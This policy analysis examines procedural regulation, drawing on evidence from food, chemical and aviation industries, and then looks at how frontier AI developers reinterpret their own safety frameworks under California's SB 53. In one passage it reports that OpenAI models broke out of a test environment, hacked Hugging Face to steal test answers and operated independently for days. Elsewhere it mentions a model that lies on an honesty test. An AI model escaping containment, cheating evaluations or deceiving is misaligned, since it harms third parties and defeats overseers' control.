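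The opposite danger is a zealous group that attacks a firm even when it is behaving well, perhaps because a dramatic fight attracts members. John Scholz's 1991 study of 34 US states found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that he measured involvement by the number of complaints, which workers may file because enforcement is already poor, and that a right to complain gives workers a much smaller role than a seat at the negotiating table. They think exclusion causes much of the zealotry. A group that cannot tell whether the firm is complying does best to attack either way, for the same reason that the agency should be strict in a single encounter. A group with full information can limit its attacks to firms that cheat.

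They support this with the example of the Australian and Swedish union federations, which were powerful and usually preferred to negotiate. Two federations are slight evidence, and the authors call their case for tripartism purely theoretical. They also accept that legal rights are not enough. A third party can make little use of those rights without money or technical advice, and this would be a considerable obstacle in a field as specialised as frontier AI.

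### Meta-regulation and the limits of the pyramid

*The Open Corporation* (2002), by the Australian legal scholar Christine Parker, examines what happens inside companies. Parker uses the term meta-regulation to mean the regulation of self-regulation. The state holds a company responsible for whether its own controls work, so officials ask how the company discovers its failures, who hears about them and what it changes as a result. Parker wants companies to be open to challenge from employees and outsiders, and wants compliance staff to have enough standing that senior managers listen to them. Her account fills in some of what reflexive law theory left vague about how a company comes to reflect. Meta-regulation also requires officials to do more than read published documents. To judge whether a developer's release reviews work, they would want to see the cases in which a review stopped or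 delayed a release.

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black 2008) argues that the pyramid leaves out too much. It focuses the regulator on how the firm responded to the last sanction. But a firm may break a rule because of pressure from competitors, or because its managers understand the problem in a way that makes the rule seem irrelevant, and a larger fine may change neither. Regulators also have limited budgets, face political constraints and share jurisdiction with other agencies, so the next sanction up the pyramid may not be available when they need it. Baldwin and Black want regulators to consider firms' attitudes, the institutional setting, how different tools interact, the regulator's own performance, and changes in any of these. The advice is sound, but such a long list gives a small office little help in deciding what to do first.

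Their most important point for frontier AI is that when a single failure could be disastrous, the regulator may have to start near the top of the pyramid instead of climbing it step by step. This matches the weakness of tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and so can punish a violation only after it happens. But a regulator who starts near the top must know which company or model is dangerous before anything has gone wrong, and so needs even more information than one who can wait.

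### Conditions to check

According to these theories, whether regulating a frontier developer's procedures can be expected to work depends on a set of factual conditions. Some can partly make up for others, as a heavy penalty does for patchy detection. But if no breaches are detected, the other conditions can't compensate, because sanctions and third parties have nothing to act on.

- The developer's framework is definite enough to break. A reader can name an act that would violate it, and someone other than the developer can object to a commitment that is too weak.
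- A regulator or another party with power finds out about a large share of breaches, and soon enough to respond.
- The penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, costs the developer more than it gains from the breach, for instance by skipping a test or releasing a model a month early.
- The regulator has usable responses between a warning letter and its most severe sanction, and developers believe that it would use them.
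- The developer expects to deal with the same regulator for years and cares about the consequences. A company that thinks its next model will decide whether it survives may not.
- Someone inside the company who wants to follow the framework can delay a release or take the matter outside, and keep their job.
- A third party that does not depend on the developer sees what the regulator sees, can afford expert advice and can act if the regulator does not.
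- Where the harm would be irreversible, someone outside management can stop a release before it happens.

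## How this kind of regulation has worked in other industries

Since about 1990, American regulators and legislatures have required food processors, chemical plants and other firms to plan for the hazards they create, and researchers have tried to measure the effects. In several cases, pollution or contamination fell after the requirement took effect. The best-known scheme without checks from outside the industry produced no measurable improvement.

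### Planning duties in food and chemicals

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain when a planning duty is the best form of regulation. A government that can easily measure results should set a standard for them. If it cannot, but firms operate similarly and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the technology. Planning duties suit the remaining case, where results are hard to measure and firms differ from one another or change quickly, as is true of frontier AI.

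How much the regulator then has to enforce depends on what the firm gains from planning and from carrying out the plan. Some firms profit from carrying out a plan once they have one, so the regulator only has to make them write it. Massachusetts relied on this when it required large users of toxic chemicals to analyse their use and plan how to reduce it, but did not require them to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer think firms more commonly gain from neither the planning nor the follow-through, in which case the regulator has to enforce both.

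A duty to follow the plan can discourage a firm from looking for problems. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a way to gain $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, and the firm will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. But suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a hazard that the regulator will make the firm fix for $2 million. The firm now expects to lose $100,000 on average, before paying for the planning. If planning costs $50,000, the firm will do it only if the expected penalty for not planning exceeds $150,000. A large frontier developer, which must comply with its own safety framework, has a similar reason not to look hard for a hazard that would be expensive to control. To counter this, a regulator must be able to judge the quality of the firm's analysis as well as whether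 the firm followed its plan.

American food regulators struggled to check the safety plans that companies wrote for themselves. From the late 1990s, federal rules required meat and poultry plants to write and follow such plans, and inspectors from the Department of Agriculture were in the plants continuously. Yet when the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them, and in 42 cases the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The inspectors could see whether a plant followed its plan, but few of them had the training to judge whether the plan was adequate. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees fish processors, visited each processor only once a year. On about half of these visits, the production line it had chosen to inspect was not running, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork.

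Nevertheless, the Department of Agriculture found *Salmonella* in meat and poultry between 10 and 60 per cent less often than before the rules, depending on the product. There were no unregulated plants to compare against. The department had also set limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* to accompany the planning rules, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in contamination came from the planning and how much from the limits.

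State pollution laws provide a better test, because some states passed them and others did not. In the 1990s, fourteen states required plants to plan how to control toxic chemicals, and a research report to the US Environmental Protection Agency treats this as a natural experiment. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) uses data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes under these laws with changes elsewhere. Plants that had to plan cut their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. As a rough guide to scale, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* estimates that a plant's releases fell by 11 to 15 per cent under a wider class of federal and state pollution prevention programmes.

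States that pass such laws may also press polluters in other ways, so some of the effect attributed to planning could have another cause. Massachusetts attributed an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions partly to its law, but many other New England states also beat the national average without a comparable programme. The plants also reported their own releases, so some of the improvement could be a change in reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

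Even if the result is correct, it may not carry over to AI. A plant that wastes less solvent spends less on solvent, so cutting waste benefits both the plant and the public. But a developer that spends another month testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons loses a month of sales and gains little for itself.

### An industry programme without outside checks

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, after a series of accidents damaged every chemical company's reputation. The worst was the 1984 leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. For example, a firm could in principle have met the duty to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Chief executives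 signed a yearly self-assessment and sent it to the association, which did not require outside verification and had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme became cleaner, using government data on toxic releases from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about 2. Relative to their sectors, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year.

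That last difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. Over the same years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a trade association could truthfully have said that its members were improving even if it had caused none of the improvement.

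King and Lenox suggest that the programme made it harder for outsiders to identify bad performers and put pressure on them, because good and bad performers had all adopted the same codes. They contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry set up to inspect its own plants. The institute twice passed an unfavourable assessment to the federal nuclear regulator, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a plant to shut down. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

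### Complying on paper

Symbolic compliance means adopting the documents and offices that a law seems to require while acting as before. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea by studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it precisely or specify what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman traced when 346 surveyed organisations set up equal opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules. She argued that an ambiguous law with weak enforcement leads organisations to create visible structures that show good faith to outsiders but leave managers free to hire and promote much as they did before.

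*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed about a thousand federal discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly took the existence of a grievance procedure or a policy as evidence that the employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether it worked. In effect, employers had helped to write the legal standard that applied to them. The same could happen in frontier AI law, because SB 53 requires developers to take account of industry best practice, and the developers decide what that practice is.

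Edelman's research does not show that every such office is useless. A structure that an employer creates for show can still give a job to someone who believes in its purpose and pushes for change. Her surveys are also better evidence of when employers adopted these structures than of what the structures did for workers.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec put more weight on incentives. American law often reduces a company's liability or punishment if the company has a compliance programme. Judges and prosecutors cannot easily tell a good programme from a poor one, so a company does best to buy the cheapest programme they will credit. The lawyers and consultants who sell these programmes gain from exaggerating the legal danger and the value of their product. Krawiec concluded that society may bear the expense of programmes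 that do not work as well as the harm from misconduct that the law now punishes less severely. She drew on other researchers' studies, many of which only compared companies that had ethics codes with companies that did not, so her case rests more on the incentives than on measured effects. The incentives still support her remedy, which is that a regulator should give credit for results, or for decisions that the programme changed, but not for merely having a programme.

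A safety system can fail even when senior management is committed to it. Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair interviewed people in Australian mining companies for *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009). Head offices had written thorough safety systems and audited the mines against them. But at some mines, workers distrusted managers after a history of industrial conflict, and local managers saw the systems as imposed by head office. People at these mines filled in the forms and went on working as they always had. The audits could miss this because they relied heavily on the forms. A worker who expects blame has no reason to report a near miss, so head office also lost the information it needed to correct the system. Interviews cannot show how common this was or how many injuries it caused.

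Frontier developers have a gap like the one between a mining company's head office and its pits. The staff who write the safety framework are seldom the engineers who train the model and prepare it for release under a deadline. An outsider who read the framework and interviewed the people who wrote it could be satisfied without learning whether the engineers follow it or have read it.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

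In US aviation, the regulator delegates checking as well as planning to the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft design meets its safety rules, and it delegates much of this work to the manufacturer's employees. Under the older system, many of these employees dealt directly with the FAA officials who had appointed them. From 2009, Boeing selected, managed and paid the members of an internal unit that approved designs on the FAA's behalf.

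For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing first told the FAA that the software had limited power and would operate only in unusual high-speed conditions. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of the change, and they agreed to Boeing's request to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 189 and 157 people.

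The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that some of Boeing's authorised representatives had known of test results that should have caused concern, such as a test pilot's slow reaction in a simulator when the software activated wrongly, and had not told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected, so a representative who did speak up could not count on the agency's support.

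An expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was sound but needed improvement. Commercial aviation had become extremely safe while the FAA was delegating more. This single failure shows one way delegation can fail, though not how often it does. The people who had the information worked for the company, and the officials who had the power to act did not know what to ask. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals whom a manufacturer selects for delegated work and barred manufacturers from interfering with them.

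### Surveillance and sanctions

Outside surveillance means someone management does not control looks at what the company is doing. A sanction is what the company loses if that person finds a breach. Most of the evidence so far comes from programs that had both or neither. For example, Responsible Care had no outside verification and no penalties, so we cannot tell from its failure which of the two it needed.

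In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised to police themselves, and the study examined which of them did. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it.

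The finding about threats has at least two explanations. A threat may replace a manager's sense of responsibility with a wish to do the minimum. Or a facility that volunteers only after a threat may just want to placate the agency. Each facility decided whether and when to make its promise, so the study cannot fully rule out the second explanation. The study also does not show that self-policing would work without penalties, because every facility in the sample could still face them under the Clean Air Act. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

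In a companion paper quoted in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), the same researchers found that facilities that committed to self-policing later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this for facilities with clean records, but none for facilities with problematic records. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of the facilities that made the commitment. This reward is understandable, but it removes one of the conditions under which facilities were found to keep their promises.

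Random inspections provide the best evidence that outside visits change results. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random and inspected with 409 similar workplaces that it had not. Injuries fell by 9.5 per cent after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent, according to a US Department of Labor review of the study. Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had found no harm to sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. The department rates the causal evidence only as moderate. The researchers did not know the full list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they built the comparison group themselves. The firms were also all single-site businesses in high-injury industries.

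The same team later ran a larger test, using a lottery that the federal workplace safety agency had held to choose which dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the result for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being selected for the inspection list cut serious injuries by 3 per cent over four years, and being inspected cut them by 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so if the estimate is right, it paid about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented. About a quarter of the workplaces not selected in the lottery were inspected within three years anyway, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was.

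Both studies concern inspections under ordinary safety rules, by inspectors who could issue fines. They show that these inspections reduce injuries, but they don't separate the effect of the inspector's presence from that of the possible fine, because none of the studies compares equally close surveillance with and without a penalty. The evidence for surveillance is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size of penalty. This fits Scholz's model, in which a penalty has no effect on a firm that never expects to be caught.

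How well this kind of regulation works also depends on who checks compliance. Auditors have a reason to please a company that chooses and pays them, as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat confirmed. Studies of workplace safety suggest that unions make official inspections more effective.

### How frontier AI differs

Close oversight of large frontier developers is affordable because there are only a handful of them, whereas the federal rule on chemical process safety covered more than 25,000 facilities. Coglianese and Lazer explain that approving plans in advance becomes too expensive when each official is responsible for many sites, which is why the US Food and Drug Administration checked fish processors' plans afterwards while its better-funded Canadian counterpart approved them beforehand. A small AI office could read every framework in full and keep staff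 at every developer. Having few members probably helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations too, but those members faced little economic competition, while AI developers compete intensely.

Having few firms also makes evaluation harder. The federal inspection trial covered more than 13,000 workplaces and still did not quite establish a 4 per cent effect. With five or ten developers, no statistical study will show whether a framework duty works, so legislators will have to judge from individual decisions and case histories. Each developer is also large enough to matter to the officials who oversee it, which raises the risk that they will defer to it as officials did to Boeing.

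Catastrophic harm is rare, which weakens the case for procedural regulation in AI. Workplaces have injuries and factories release chemicals every year, so regulators and researchers can see when a safety plan is not working. An AI developer could ignore its framework for years without visible consequences and take this as evidence that the framework was too cautious. Companies do have some private reason to prevent a catastrophe, since it could destroy them. But a company can lose only what it is worth, and the damage to other people could be far larger.

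When outcomes are hard to measure, there is more reason to require companies to plan than to set a standard for results, but companies can also more easily comply on paper without changing what they do. King and Lenox could not have shown that Responsible Care was failing if federal law had not already required factories to report their releases of each chemical. There is no comparable public record of how dangerous each AI model is, so a weak framework and a strong one can be hard to tell apart from outside.

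Fast technical change strengthens the case for letting developers write their own plans but makes those plans harder to check. Officials in the meat inspection programme's two largest offices told Congress's audit office that they might need up to five more years to review all the plants' plans. AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator working at that pace would be approving safeguards for models their developers had already replaced. Fast change also makes a company's record a poorer guide to its future conduct. Regulators of chemical plants could tell from past inspections which facilities to trust, but a developer that kept its promises while its models were harmless has not yet had to keep one that would mean giving up a major release.

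## How developers interpret and rewrite their own safety rules

A developer that must follow its own safety framework still chooses how much to promise in it, what its words mean and when to change them. Between August 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic each made such choices that critics saw as a way to avoid keeping an earlier promise. The most detailed public argument was about an OpenAI model and depended on one line in a table.

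### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contained the company's rules for such a release. It sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft and, before releasing it to the public, guard against misuse. For "large-scale internal deployment", it must also have safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developer's intentions.

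GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It passed 80 per cent of the company's simulated network attacks, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model qualified as High, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule it out. The company added safeguards against misuse, such as automatic monitoring of users' requests, but had much less protection against misalignment. It reviewed its own staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use.

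OpenAI explained in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it also had no robust test for it and relied on proxies.

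The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working alone. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said its proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and its internal experts, including the company leaders who oversee the framework, had agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

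The text mostly supports the critics. The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the 2025 framework, but in a column describing the risk that an autonomous model could get around OpenAI's controls, which would undermine the company's ability to manage every other danger. The next column lists the required safeguards and contains no such condition. The framework did provide a way to argue that safeguards are unnecessary where the risk is absent. It lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm. Such a claim belongs in a safeguards report, with evidence, for the oversight group to review. On this reading, OpenAI could have used a lack of autonomy to satisfy the requirement, but instead treated it as a reason that the requirement did not apply.

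The framework's entry on long-range autonomy is less clear. In it, OpenAI promises a misalignment report if a model is rated High or Critical in any area. Either side could cite this sentence, because it sets no condition about autonomy but appears in the row for that ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is useful here because its author was not arguing a side in a dispute. The post says a High cyber rating "probably" requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

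OpenAI's position is weak even if one accepts its reading. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a company that cannot rule out dangerous autonomy should treat the model as having it. OpenAI had followed this rule for cybersecurity. The evidence on autonomy was mixed. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks.

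In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a closed test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported that the models had operated independently for days (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that OpenAI could no longer argue that its models lack autonomy. His argument is persuasive for the newer models, but the incident is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

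The next dispute was whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, they had. He also thought this could be disputed, because one of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

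In August, OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. The company said it responded by temporarily slowing the pace of scaling, which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. Whether this was the promised halt depends on what counts as "development" and whether OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards before it resumed, both of which OpenAI decides.

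In February, California's Attorney General would not say whether his office was investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex release. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim depends on the line that the two sides disputed in February, so the case is unlikely to settle its meaning.

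### Which models a promise covers

Google's dispute was about whether a model was new. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google's framework promises a fresh risk evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that when the group asked for one, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluation applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep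 Think had already been running on this newer model.

Google may have kept its promise to evaluate if it did the further evaluations, but outsiders had no published results to check. Whether a model counts as new also matters under SB 53, which requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. This gives developers a reason to describe a model as an old one.

xAI had a numerical rule. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when the model acts by itself, as coding models do. No law yet bound xAI to its framework.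 But the case shows that a precise number does not prevent this kind of dispute if the developer decides afterwards which models the number applies to.

### A separate document for the law

A developer can avoid disputes over wording by giving the state a document that commits it to little. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, committed the company to put a given safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a given capability. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. Anthropic says this framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers of capability. Gallagher objects that it attaches no binding safeguards to those tiers. SB 53 therefore makes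 a vague document binding, while the detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy.

Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because, as its announcement argued, companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" under the law (reported in Wu 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). That protection now applied mainly to the thinner of Anthropic's two documents.

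OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as the company's framework under SB 53. This document defines its top cybersecurity tier almost exactly as the Preparedness Framework defines Critical, but attaches different consequences to it.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
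| Status under SB 53 since May 2026 | Voluntary | OpenAI's legal framework |
| Model automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Security controls, misuse safeguards and, for large-scale internal use, misalignment safeguards | "Appropriate" mitigations |
| Model carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Appropriate" mitigations |
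| Remaining risk too high | No deployment | No deployment without further mitigations |

The new document has no equivalent of the line at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If OpenAI released a similar model today, the Midas Project could not make the same allegation based on the legal framework alone.

The laws and the voluntary policies define the risk differently, which is a respectable reason for having two documents. The Preparedness Framework deals with harm to thousands of people or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas SB 53 starts at far smaller losses. A developer that used only its old policy might leave out risks the law covers. OpenAI (2026) also said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. Neither point explains why the legal document could not attach specific safeguards to its tiers.

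A company that advertised a voluntary policy and secretly ignored it could be liable under SB 53's ban on false statements. But the company could claim it acted in good faith, so a breach of the legal framework is easier to prove.

In Europe, OpenAI's document is only the public summary of a longer framework, so officials there may see more. In California, the same text is the whole framework, apart from any redactions, so it is all the Attorney General can enforce.

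### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer committed the company to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

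Karnofsky's argument deserves more weight than critics usually give it. If crossing a threshold triggers a very expensive response, the people who measure the model have a reason to find that it is below the threshold, and the measurements are rarely clear. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review* reports that Anthropic said one lesson of the old policy was how hard it is to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that no longer has to stop may describe its models more frankly, and the new version added published risk reports and outside review. But a frank report protects people only if it changes what the company does, and Anthropic removed the clause that most clearly required it to change course.

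Kaplan's argument about competition supports binding every developer better than it supports binding none. Gallagher concludes that the policy failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone. OpenAI anticipated the same pressure in its framework, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must publicly admit doing so, overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. This clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards without rewriting the framework, but it requires more explanation than SB 53 requires for a rewrite.

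Making Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy legally binding would not have preserved its commitment to pause. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes its reasons, and Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons. The law would have made a difference only if Anthropic had crossed a threshold and continued without pausing while the old policy was still in force.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

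Mowshowitz, who thinks that OpenAI broke SB 53, pointed out that enforcing the law in this case would punish OpenAI for making good commitments and admitting that it had not met them. He also thought the possible fines too small to delay a release by a day. Such fines could still discourage developers from making promises in their frameworks. Delaying a major model for a month means losing a month of sales and perhaps a lead over competitors, but leaving a promise out of a legal document costs almost nothing, so even a small chance of a $1 million penalty and an embarrassing lawsuit is reason enough to leave it out.

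If this incentive is strong, frameworks should have become less specific since the laws took effect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides a baseline. It compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies did all three. Since then, Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's legal framework omits the promise to halt development that remains in its voluntary one.

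xAI has moved in the same direction. Its December 2025 framework still had two numerical conditions for deployment: the honesty threshold, and a limit of one answer in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry. By August 2026 it had removed both, according to *AI 177 Part 1*, a LessWrong post. xAI replaced them with terms from the EU's Code, such as "risk tiers" and "safety margins", and did not define them.

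The new laws seem to have widened the range of topics that developers write about, while developers made fewer specific commitments on each. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its legal framework covers it again as "harmful manipulation". The legal framework also adds tiers for loss of control and a procedure for responding to incidents.

Liability is only one possible cause. Karnofsky and Kaplan attributed Anthropic's change to measurement and competition, and that policy was voluntary. xAI may have been copying the EU's vocabulary. The evidence comes from three companies, and METR's count predates the changes, so it is unclear whether the other nine did the same. The separate legal documents are the best evidence for the incentive, because both companies kept more detailed promises where breaking them carries less legal risk.

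### Minimum content, notice and outside standards

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued against the obvious remedy of having the law specify what a framework must contain. In Gallagher's summary, Ball regards the openness of SB 53 as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and technologists should lead. Some evidence supports him. OpenAI changed its cybersecurity tests with almost every major release, and it warned that even a model that did well on all three current tests might not be dangerous. If legislators had copied xAI's honesty threshold into law in 2025, the law would have allowed models that lie 49 per cent of the time.

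Ball's argument is stronger against fixing tests and numbers in a statute than against setting rules for a framework's structure. A legislature could require a developer to name the safeguards that go with each threshold, the models the threshold covers and the person who decides whether a model has crossed it. It could also require the developer to assume that a model has a dangerous ability if the developer has no adequate test for it. This last rule would have settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute even on OpenAI's reading, and officials could apply it without knowing anything about cybersecurity.

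The EU's Code already does some of this. As METR quotes it, signatories must define risk tiers by what a model can do, make the tiers measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. xAI signed this chapter of the Code, so its undefined public tiers would not meet these requirements unless the version it gives the AI Office is more exact.

OpenAI has also asked California to require some minimum content. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, accepted that such rules might be necessary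 but warned that they could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Legislators could limit that effect by applying the new duties only to developers above the existing $500 million revenue threshold.

SB 53 already requires developers to give reasons for changing their frameworks, which imposes little burden, but the duty leaves a gap when a developer reinterprets its framework without changing the text. OpenAI announced its narrower reading in a note to a system card and left the framework to be clarified in a later version. A law could treat any published reinterpretation that reduces a developer's duties as a change to the framework. It could also tell courts to read unclear wording against the developer, as they often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, but some would respond by promising less, so the law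 would also need to set minimum content for frameworks.

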